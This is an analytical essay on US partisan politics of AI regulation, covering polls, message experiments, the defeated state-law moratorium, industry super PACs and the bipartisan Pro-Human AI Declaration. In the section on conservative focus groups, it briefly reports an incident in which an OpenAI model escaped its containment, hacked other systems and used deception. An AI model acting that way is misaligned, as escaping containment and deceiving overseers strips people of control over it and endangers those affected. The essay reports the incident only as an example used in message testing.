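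YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken a few days after Trump's "hoax" remark, found that 29 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious. A single poll can't show whether the remark changed opinion, and the gap on AI risk had been growing for some time. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worried about that outcome rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, which Trump's remark doesn't explain.

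Republicans also kept some views that Trump didn't share. In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) still found concern about speed in both parties in September, although Trump had been arguing against a slowdown. The two polls worded the question differently, so a small drop among Republicans could have gone unnoticed.

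The November remarks are harder to assess because Republicans' mood worsened for other reasons after their party lost the midterms. Brenan (2026), in *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours*, found them less satisfied with the country's direction. Even if Republicans became more worried about AI that month, the defeat could explain it as easily as anything Trump said. The available polls don't show that he changed Republican opinion on AI risk between September and November, but they are too coarse to rule it out.

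Trump's name may help more when he favours a safety measure. In May, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI for national security risks before release. Seventy-seven percent supported the plan and 13 percent opposed it. ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, didn't ask a comparison group about the same plan without Trump's name, or with Biden's. The voters had also just answered a question about terrorists and hostile governments misusing AI, which probably raised support.

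### Who kept their position?

Andrew Bailey is the clearest example of a politician who changed position. He argued against federal pressure on platforms in *Murthy* and later threatened OpenAI. Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing and then considered a government veto over new models. Unlike Bailey, he could reasonably argue that the models had become far more dangerous in the meantime.

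Most of the documented reversals by politicians are by Republicans, partly because Republicans have run the federal government since January 2025 and Democrats have had fewer chances to reverse their positions. But Democratic voters show the largest swing in Gallup's data.

Cato and FIRE have the best claim to consistency. Both warned about government pressure on AI companies while Biden was president and opposed it under Trump. Some social conservatives have also opposed their own leaders. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies, attacked Republican leaders for trying to "jam" federal preemption into must-pass bills. Josh Hawley proposed licensing advanced AI under Biden and still wanted federal inspection under Trump, although his proposals would restrain only companies.

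Many of those who criticised their own side had little to lose. Tillis was retiring, Ball had left the White House, and think tanks don't run for office. But any law against AI-enabled power concentration needs votes from politicians who want to keep their seats. Democrats will face a similar choice when they take over Congress in January 2027. They will find it easy to investigate how Trump put pressure on Anthropic, but harder to support limits that would also bind the next Democratic president.

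## Does a message about concentrated power persuade both sides?

Nobody has shown that a message about concentrated power persuades both sides. The main tests of AI messages either leave out concentrated power, mix it with other arguments, or don't report how Democrats and Republicans responded to it. Their results suggest that jobs, child safety and real accidents appeal to people in both parties, so a message about power has strong competition.

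### Why agreement is not persuasion

A message test measures which arguments persuade people. In the most reliable kind, researchers randomly split people into groups, give one group no message and each of the others a different one, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, any difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the messages.

An ordinary poll can't show whether a message persuades people. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found in May that 62.7 percent of Americans agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations, but that doesn't show that making this argument would increase support for regulating AI. If 60 percent of people who read the argument supported a law requiring safety tests, and so did 60 percent of people who read nothing, the argument would not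 have raised support for the law. Some of the people who agreed with it would have supported the law already, and the rest wouldn't see why it calls for a law.

A message can also work best on people who start out disagreeing with it, so a campaigner who relies on a poll can overlook the people it would persuade most. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) had some people read a gloomy speech about AI and work. Those readers became more likely to give job losses as a reason for politicians to act, and most of the change came from people who had been optimistic about AI and jobs.

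### Which arguments do people say would move them?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages picked at random and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as very important.

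Messages about jobs did best in the October 2025 test, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Respondents also tended to pick inequality as unpersuasive, although it did better with those aged 25 to 34. The main difference by party was on weapons of mass destruction, where messages appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

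Concentrated power wasn't one of the six themes. The closest was inequality, which did poorly. But conservatives in the Clearer Thinking survey were less worried about inequality and not noticeably less worried about power, so that result may be weak evidence of how a message about power would do.

The test also had no comparison group and relied on people's guesses about what would make them act. Those guesses may be wrong. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme might produce fewer petitions than its score suggests. The scores are also relative, so even the last-place theme could persuade some people.

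### Has anyone tested a power argument?

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has come closest to testing this. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on research with 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in three survey experiments. The last experiment compared 14 messages with no message. Four of the messages were about power, and two of those described a system rigged by the wealthy or by big corporations.

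The other two were each paired with a message that left power out, which makes them more useful. In one pair, the plain message said that AI "echoes" the biases of society, and the power message said that it echoes the interests of people in positions of power. Compared with reading nothing, the plain message increased belief in the harm of biased AI-generated content by 1.75 percent, and the power message increased it by 6.5 percent. Only the larger effect was statistically significant. That doesn't prove that mentioning power made the difference, because FrameWorks Institute compared each message with the no-message group, not with the other message in its pair. If the groups were equal in size, only about 225 people read each message, so the gap between the two could be due to chance.

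A person can also believe that biased AI does harm without supporting a law. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, states that framing AI in terms of power increases support for regulation. The surveys asked about ten policies, but the published results for the power messages cover only beliefs about harm. The evidence for the toolkit's claim comes from interviews with 50 people in August 2024, before and after they read sample messages. After reading about power, people began to suggest solutions such as regulating the industry. There was no comparison group, and one of the messages they had just read included a call to "hold corporations accountable", so they may have been repeating it.

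FrameWorks recruited Republicans and Democrats in realistic proportions but published no results by party. This is a serious gap, because both "rigged system" messages said the harm falls mostly on "Black, Brown, and low-income communities". Many conservatives would take that phrase as a sign that the message came from the left. The toolkit describes its audience as "progressive movements". The surveys are also old, dating from between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had much experience of chatbots.

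The FrameWorks strategy has another drawback for anyone worried about catastrophic risk. It recommends telling people that AI has no awareness or consciousness, partly because this reassured interviewees who feared that AI might take over. A campaign that followed all its advice could win support for regulating biased hiring software while making people less worried about a catastrophe.

In October and early November 2024, Battiston and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment (they had published their plan in advance) with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either nothing or an invented politician's speech that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. The pessimistic speech warned that the benefits would be concentrated "in the hands of tech tycoons", and the balanced one said this might happen. In both speeches, which were mainly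 about jobs, this was a single line, and it concerned who gets the money more than who gets control. No group read the same speech without that line, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the rest of the speech.

The speeches changed opinions. The pessimistic one raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one raised it by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. But there is little sign that mentioning tycoons caused these changes. Among Americans, support for restricting big technology companies rose by 3 points after the pessimistic speech and by 2.5 points after the optimistic speech, which never mentioned tycoons. It rose by 5.6 points after the balanced speech, and only this effect was clearly more than chance.

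None of the speeches made people more willing to sign a petition about AI. The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness by 3 and 3.5 points, and the pessimistic speech had no clear effect. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore doesn't fit the pessimistic speech, which most resembled a warning. Far fewer participants signed a petition than said they would, about 3 percent compared with almost 43 percent.

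The researchers found no significant difference between how left-wing and right-wing participants responded. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a message that works on both sides, but it shows only that a speech about jobs need not divide people. The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the experimental groups no longer differed in their views on policy, so a campaign would have to keep repeating its message.

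### What moved conservatives?

The best clues about conservatives come from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women who met in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show which lines they like as they listen to a script.

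The July script said people should worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Perhaps conservatives saw the three men as part of the elite, or suspected them of advertising their own products.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. The new script worked with both conservatives and liberals, who no longer saw catastrophic risk as scaremongering. The incident may not be the only reason, because Engagious also made other changes to the script, such as admitting that the danger sounded like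 science fiction.

Both groups of conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. The proposals included having the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks and requiring companies to be able to switch their systems off in a crisis. Some liberals also had doubts, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A message about concentrated power could easily provoke that question, but with a specific rule, people at least know what officials would be allowed to do.

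The script listed "humans using AI to gain control over others" as a future danger, along with people using AI to cause a catastrophe and AI threatening humans by itself. Engagious doesn't report reactions to that line separately, so we don't know whether it helped. But conservatives accepted the script as a whole with the line in it, which is weak evidence against the fear that any mention of power makes AI safety look left-wing.

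We can't tell from these groups what share of conservatives would respond the same way, because focus groups are small, their members aren't a random sample, and they influence each other. Engagious also found in July that participants supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. If that is true of voters generally, a campaign would need to persuade people that the policies are urgent, but may not need to persuade many of them that the policies are good. It's unclear whether a message about concentrated power would convince people of the urgency.

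Toscano and Stone ran a larger test, with results by party, in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. They told each person that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district had taken one of three positions on AI, assigned at random, and asked if this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who would limit state AI laws. The researchers warn against taking people's reports about their own votes too literally, but the random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair. None of the three positions was about stopping a small group from taking control.

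### Power, inequality, oligarchs, surveillance or censorship?

Most of the evidence on wording measures agreement rather than persuasion. Talk of a rich elite appears to divide voters by party. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the Democratic data firm Blue Rose Research, reports a December 2025 survey in which 88 percent of Harris voters, 67 percent of swing voters and 41 percent of Trump voters said that things in America are "rigged for the elite". Among Trump voters, 47 percent said that things are mostly fair. The question wasn't about AI, and some Trump voters may have taken it as a criticism of him because he was in office.

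Trump voters were more willing to side against technology companies on the subject of jobs. In March 2026, 50 percent of them wanted the government to help people who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited the companies' profits, while 24 percent preferred incentives for the companies to keep innovating. The two questions differ too much to compare cleanly, but the results fit with how well jobs did in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

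A conservative version of the elite message might do better. Toscano and Stone showed people several quotations without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with a statement by Josh Hawley that AI is "against the working man" and is working to "install a rich and powerful elite". Only a quotation from Pope Leo XIV had a wider margin of agreement over disagreement. Hawley's statement also appeals to liberty and patriotism, so we can't tell how much of the agreement was with its claim about the elite.

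There is some evidence that anti-oligarch messages persuade people, but it is awkward for anyone building a cross-party alliance. Blue Rose Research ran experiments on over 1,000 political videos and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In one video, the speaker describes corporations firing everyone and keeping the profits, and promises guaranteed jobs, health care and housing. The promises may have persuaded people more than the attack on corporations. Even if the attack persuaded them, raising support for Democrats helps a Democratic campaign and is close to what the dilution objection predicts. Blue Rose doesn't report whether the same message would help a Republican.

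Researchers have paid much less attention to surveillance. Engagious included privacy in its list of current problems, and FrameWorks tested two messages about companies collecting personal data without consent, but neither published results by party. None of these studies tested censorship, the complaint conservatives make most often about AI. The messages about power almost always blamed corporations or the rich, and hardly ever the government. So even a full set of results by party would mostly show how people respond to the progressive version of the fear.

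### The missing experiment

A better experiment would give everyone the same short warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One group would read nothing else. Three other groups would also read that a few people could use AI to take permanent control of the country, with one version naming company executives, another naming federal officials, and the third naming no one in particular. Comparing these groups with the people who read only the warning would test the dilution objection directly by showing whether the message about power gains or loses support. Another group should read the warning and a paragraph about jobs, since a power message that helps less than a jobs message may not be worth using.

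The researchers should ask about a specific law, such as mandatory testing of the most powerful models, and then give people a chance to write to their member of Congress. They should also ask readers to guess which party the author supports. If adding the paragraph about executives made Republicans guess "Democrat" more often, that would be a warning sign even if support for the law did not fall. A second survey a month or two later would show whether any effect lasted.

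*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an online experiment registered to run from August to November 2026, has a useful measure of commitment, in which participants divide a $100 donation among four organisations. But it varies which part of their identity participants think about before they judge AI, rather than which argument they hear.

The missing experiment would have to be large. Suppose half of Republicans support the law after reading only the basic warning. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point rise in support, the researchers would need about 1,570 Republicans in each group. FrameWorks had about 90 in each group in its last survey, assuming the groups were equal. To detect whether the message moved one party five points more than the other, researchers would need about 3,140 Democrats and 3,140 Republicans in each of two groups, or roughly 12,500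 people for a single version of the message.

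## What have left and right done together about AI?

Left and right have together defeated a federal freeze on state AI laws, stopped data centres and signed a declaration of 33 principles. They have passed few laws together, and no federal law that limits how much control a small group could gain through AI. So far they have mostly worked together to block things, which only requires them to agree on what to stop. To pass a law, they have to agree on a specific proposal and find the votes for it.

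### Stopping the moratorium on state laws

The best-known joint success came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99-1 to remove an AI provision from Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large package of tax and spending changes that Republicans were trying to pass. An early version of the bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress had no general AI law, so AI companies would have faced few AI-specific rules anywhere in the country. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it.

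Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. The final version required any state that wanted a share of $500 million in new AI-related broadband funding to stop enforcing its AI laws for five years, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). In theory, a state could refuse the money and keep its laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the clause also threatened states' eligibility for the main $42.5 billion broadband programme. Cruz denied this. If Cantwell was right, few states could have afforded to refuse.

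The five-year version was a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It exempted laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's voice, but only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Cantwell attacked that phrase in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, and critics thought the condition would make the exemption nearly worthless. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to respond safely to suicidal teenagers burdens chatbots by design, so a company could argue in court that the burden is disproportionate.

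Blackburn abandoned the deal after about a day, on the night of 30 June, and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to delete the whole clause. She later told the Senate that there were still "problems with the language". Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsored the amendment. It passed 99 to 1 at 4:24 in the morning, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina the only senator against (Senate Press Gallery, 2025).

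This margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to delete his own clause, presumably because he had already lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 senators on the Democratic side opposed the clause, they needed four Republicans to remove it. Blackburn, Collins and Josh Hawley were already against it, which left them one short. Nobody knows how many of the other 50 Republicans would have joined them if the result had been in doubt. Cruz said the compromise "would have passed easily" had Blackburn kept to it. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the close count makes his claim believable.

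### How much was fear of concentrated power?

The opponents had many different reasons. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reports that on 18 June Blackburn and Cantwell had appeared at a press briefing with their states' attorneys general, one Republican and one Democrat. State officials didn't want Washington to cancel their laws. In Tennessee, the clause could have halted enforcement of laws on deepfakes and on AI in schools, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Cantwell's office, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, listed opponents from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the progressive Center for American Progress.

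In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, Cantwell also collected 13 statements against the Cruz-Blackburn compromise. Child safety comes up most often. The dockworkers' union worried about automation in ports and warehouses, and a road safety group worried about driverless cars. Three statements attack "Big Tech" by name, but none warns that a few people could use AI to take control of the country. Cantwell chose these statements to win a vote, so she evidently didn't expect that warning to help much.

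Some Republicans did talk about power. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, praised the states as checks on what may be "the most powerful corporations in human history" (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). After the vote, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wrote "This is how you take on big tech!" (The Markup, 2025). Markey, a Democrat, said that Congress would not sell out children to enrich "Big Tech billionaires".

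Blackburn's conduct suggests that power was not her main concern. For a day she accepted a five-year federal freeze on most state AI laws, provided that the laws protecting children and musicians survived. Someone who mainly valued the states as a check on powerful companies would have thought that a bad deal. She also said that states should be free to act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, so she opposed this preemption without opposing preemption in general.

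Hostility to the companies probably helped senators from both parties vote together, but concerns about child safety and states' rights seem to have mattered more. The vote still helped disperse power, because fifty legislatures that can each make rules for AI are harder for a company to win over, or for a president to control, than one Congress.

### Preemption after July 2025

By November 2025 Republicans were trying again to limit state regulation of AI. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found the party openly split. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, insisted that states "must retain the right to regulate" AI. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies blamed Trump's AI policy on David Sacks, whom he called a representative of Big Tech. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut,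 came closest to a warning about concentrated power when he said that the AI industry "controls this White House".

Congress didn't act, and in December Trump issued his order to sue states and withhold funds from them. The order is weaker than a statute, which would override conflicting state laws. Without one, the administration has to persuade judges that a state law breaks some existing federal rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move to preempt state law since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

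In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious attempt at a bargain by releasing a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year. The draft would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

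The bipartisan draft bill offers something to two possible coalition partners. The industry would get one set of rules for development, and people worried about dangerous models would get regular inspections. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates opposed the bill and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the plan did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

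The draft had sponsors from both parties, but they were not from the Sanders and Bannon wings. Congress has one bipartisan group that wants a single national standard and another that objects to preemption, so calling AI policy "bipartisan" doesn't show which group is winning. By the end of November 2026, neither had won. Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI rules and no national standard to replace them.

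### The industry's super PACs

The AI industry has its own alliance across party lines, so its influence can't be blamed on Republicans alone. Its biggest super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the main backers. Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, runs the network with Zac Moffatt, who heads the consulting firm Targeted Victory. Meta set up a separate super PAC to oppose state politicians it considers critical of the industry, according to Sludge (2025). Sludge also found Meta and Waymo staff on the attendance list of a Democratic governors' gathering shortly before Trump's preemption order.

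Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies had used to help defeat Democrats in 2024. Weigel points out that Fairshake met little resistance because few Americans own cryptocurrency or have strong feelings about it, whereas many voters already disliked AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on AI safety standards. Bores was not close to the front of a crowded Democratic primary, and the attack gave him attention he couldn't have bought. He said the industry feared him as an obstacle to its "quest for unbridled control over the American worker". Because this happened months before anyone voted, it shows that the spending can backfire by publicizing its target, but not that it loses elections.

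Some candidates the industry backed with its spending lost in November 2026, including the Republican senator in South Carolina, but a few defeats in a bad year for Republicans are too little evidence to judge how well the spending works. Even a complete list of wins and losses would be hard to interpret. Super PACs can improve their apparent success by backing candidates in safe seats. Some of their influence also comes before any vote, when a legislator decides not to sponsor an AI bill because it could bring a million dollars of hostile advertising, and nobody can count the bills that go unwritten for this reason.

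The industry also changed what it asked for. Soon after the attack on Bores, the super PAC's nonprofit arm ran advertisements urging Congress to set AI standards that would protect children and jobs while letting American companies win. Concerns about children and jobs had helped defeat the moratorium.

### Stopping data centres

Opposition to data centres is the most successful joint action so far, judged by the number of things it has stopped. Opponents won nearly every local contest in the 2026 midterms without needing a national organisation or a shared theory of what is wrong with AI. A data centre needs land, power and usually a permit, so local residents can refuse it in ways they can't refuse a chatbot.

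Electricity bills seem to be the main reason. When a utility builds power lines or generating plants for a data centre, it may recover the cost from all its customers. If a million households split a $500 million cost equally, each pays $500 over the life of the equipment. Several Democrats campaigned in 2025 on making companies pay more for their own energy, and Weigel found that they won wherever they campaigned on limiting AI. This fitted the party's wider message about the cost of living, so the wins are weak evidence of voters' views on AI. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that even at a New York meeting of Humans First, a group that campaigns against the AI companies, some attendees were neighbours wondering whether data centres would raise their electricity bills.

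One way to tell whether residents oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or because they fear concentrated power would be to see what happens when a company offers to pay for all its own electricity. If residents drop their objections, bills were the problem. If they still object, the reason could be that they don't want a few distant companies deciding what happens to their town, though noise, water and the loss of farmland would have to be ruled out too. The midterm results can't answer the question, because they don't show why people voted against a data centre.

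The two motives can also mix. A resident who first complains about a utility bill may later ask why the utility listened to the company and not to its own customers, which is a fairly modest question about power.

Blocking data centres also does little to spread control over AI. A company that can't build in one county will often build in the next, or abroad. If new sites became scarce everywhere, the firms that already own large data centres would face fewer competitors. A local ban could therefore make AI-enabled power concentration slightly worse, unless it slows the whole industry enough to give lawmakers time to act.

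### Signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The most ambitious attempt to say what left and right both want is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 March. After several drafting workshops, about 90 people met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives, none of whom had known who else was coming. Joe Allen, the populist critic of AI, was surprised by how quickly they agreed. Every position in the final text had the approval of at least 94 percent of those attending.

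The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such meetings through their size and money. In 2017 the institute had included the industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and representatives of Google supported its Asilomar principles for AI research, and several of those supporters went on to lead the race that the institute now wants to stop. The exclusion is understandable, but it makes the 94 percent less impressive, because the participants already distrusted AI companies and nobody was there to argue the other side.

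The signatories still span a wide political range. On the left they include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, Progressive Democrats of America and Ralph Nader. On the right they include Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Institute for Family Studies and Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The total number of names is much less significant, because anyone can endorse the text online and the list contains duplicates.

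Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself, but that legislators would get nervous if it joined with other unions, churches and some allies on the right. This practical argument doesn't require the allies to agree about anything else.

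The Declaration has a whole section on avoiding concentration of power, which contains six principles:

- AI monopolies that concentrate power "must be avoided".
- AI's economic benefits should be shared broadly.
- AI companies should get no bailouts and no exemption from regulatory oversight.
- AI development should solve real problems and create "authentic value".
- Decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need democratic support, not "unilateral corporate or government decree".
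- AI must not irreversibly limit humanity's control over its future.

The last principle comes closest to addressing the irreversible control that Stead and Hobbs describe. The ban on exemptions could be read as opposing a moratorium like the Senate's, but the text doesn't mention state laws, and a supporter of preemption could argue that federal oversight is enough.

These principles commit signatories to very little. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree with the "spirit" of the text. A progressive who proposes breaking up Google and a conservative who proposes only an end to subsidies can both sign the principle on monopolies. That principle doesn't set a market share at which a company becomes a monopoly, or specify who would decide. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted in its endorsement that some provisions on liability and competition would need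 elaboration before they could become policy. The monopoly principle was among the least popular in the Future of Life Institute's poll, although most voters backed it.

Most of the section concerns companies. Government appears as a possible threat in only one of the six principles, and none covers a president with an obedient automated army. Elsewhere in the Declaration, signatories agree that AI must not curtail free speech or serve "authoritarian interests". But they call for independent overseers with the power to prohibit AI systems before anyone develops them. They don't explain who would appoint the overseers or how to stop a president from using them against companies the president dislikes. The Fable dispute, in which the White House restricted an AI model without publishing a standard, shows why these omissions matter.

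### The libertarians and the tech right

No major libertarian organisation has signed. The signatories do not include the Cato Institute, the Reason Foundation's magazine, the R Street Institute, FIRE or the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. These groups could accept parts of the text, such as the principles on privacy, bailouts and regulatory capture. But the signatories also want to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and to test chatbots "like drugs". Libertarians have objected for decades to how the government tests drugs. Discussing a different statement on AI, the Cato Institute asked whether politicians can ever steer a new technology without suppressing innovation or protecting the largest companies.

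Some organisations that didn't sign had staff at the New Orleans event. The institute's page for the event lists two people from the Heritage Foundation and one each from EPIC and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The signatories therefore can't claim to speak for Heritage, the best-known conservative think tank, or the ACLU, the country's best-known civil liberties group. Not signing doesn't prove that an organisation objected, since many are slow to sign anything or avoid joint statements altogether.

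The tech right is missing because the Declaration is directed against it. NBC News reported that Sacks called Humans First, one of the signatories, "a censorship power play". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn notes that others in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would help China. Alan Minsky of Progressive Democrats of America told Nguyen that he couldn't foresee political opposition to the text from left or right, but this leaves out Sacks.

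Sacks's phrase also expresses a fear of concentrated power. He thinks the people seizing control are activists who want to decide what AI may do. The Declaration unites people who fear companies, but without libertarians and the tech right, it leaves out most of the people who fear regulators most. Those people would have been the most likely to ask for limits on the proposed overseers.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

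The institute brought the coalition to Washington on 15 September 2026 for a "Pro-Human Assembly". *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bernie Sanders told the audience regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". He said Congress had been asleep under both parties, and asked AI executives to stop funding super PACs against candidates who want strong rules. Bannon spoke next and criticized the industry in similar terms: "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore."

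Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying the party chips and access to American technology, before turning to rules at home.

These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since the United States could restrict China's supply of chips and then offer to relax the restrictions as part of a treaty. But Bannon described the quarantine as something to do first, which could make it harder to get the cooperation each side would need to check that the other is keeping the treaty. The disagreement also exposes the coalition to the industry's favourite argument, that regulating AI at home means losing to China. Sanders would answer that both countries can slow down together, while Bannon would say that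 America can keep China behind. An opponent in Congress could use a hearing to turn them against each other on this point.

Curi noticed the same problem in the rest of the programme, where speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those should be. Sanders and Greg Casar were about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and finding a Republican co-sponsor for a bill is much harder than arranging a joint event.

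Some on the left dislike some of the people in this alliance. Spitfire News took a sceptical look at Humans First, whose director of conservative coalitions, Amy Kremer, had co-founded Women for Trump. At a town hall in Manhattan the organisers stressed that the group was nonpartisan, but Spitfire News found its MAGA members throughout its social media. They worry that progressives who come to hear about AI may lend respectability to people whose other politics they oppose.

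The fear of concentrated power is also a reason to object to such an alliance. Bannon wants the president to use his power against the AI industry, so a progressive who joined him would be helping to build support for a stronger presidency, even while thinking it is already too strong. Weingarten would presumably answer that opponents can demand the same thing without trusting each other. That works well for defeating a bill, after which the allies can part ways, but less well for creating a regulator, because someone has to run it. Under the current president, that could well be someone Bannon likes and Sanders doesn't.

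### Passing laws

Congress has passed at least one AI-related law with overwhelming support from both parties. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law helps victims but doesn't limit the power of AI developers. Some free-speech groups warned that people could abuse the removal process to get lawful posts taken down, so on the libertarian view the law may add to the danger of concentrated power.

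The states have done more. At a press conference before the 2025 Senate vote, Cantwell said that 24 of them had begun to regulate AI in some way the year before. In much of this, the parties acted separately more than together. Republican-run Tennessee protects musicians' voices from AI imitation, and Democratic-run California has a law on disclosing AI-generated content. Neither majority needed the other party's votes. But both parties had laws to defend when Cruz proposed to freeze them, which is partly why the coalition that blocked the proposal was so broad.

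An attempt to regulate AI in Florida failed even though one party was in charge. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, backed an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have required a parent's permission before a child could have an account with a companion chatbot. It passed the state senate, but Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the house, refused to give it a vote. Kremer led a group from Humans First to his office to demand one. Spitfire News reports that the bill's opponents included people who object to age-verification software and digital identity checks. Protecting children from companies would have required the state to have a way to identify who was a child, and that revived conservative and libertarian fears of surveillance.

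## Which remedies could both sides accept?

Both sides could most easily accept limits on government surveillance, followed by antitrust action against the largest technology companies. People on the left and right have supported these remedies for years but have mostly failed to secure them. Licensing, public ownership and a ban on superintelligence divide the two sides more, because each would give officials new powers.

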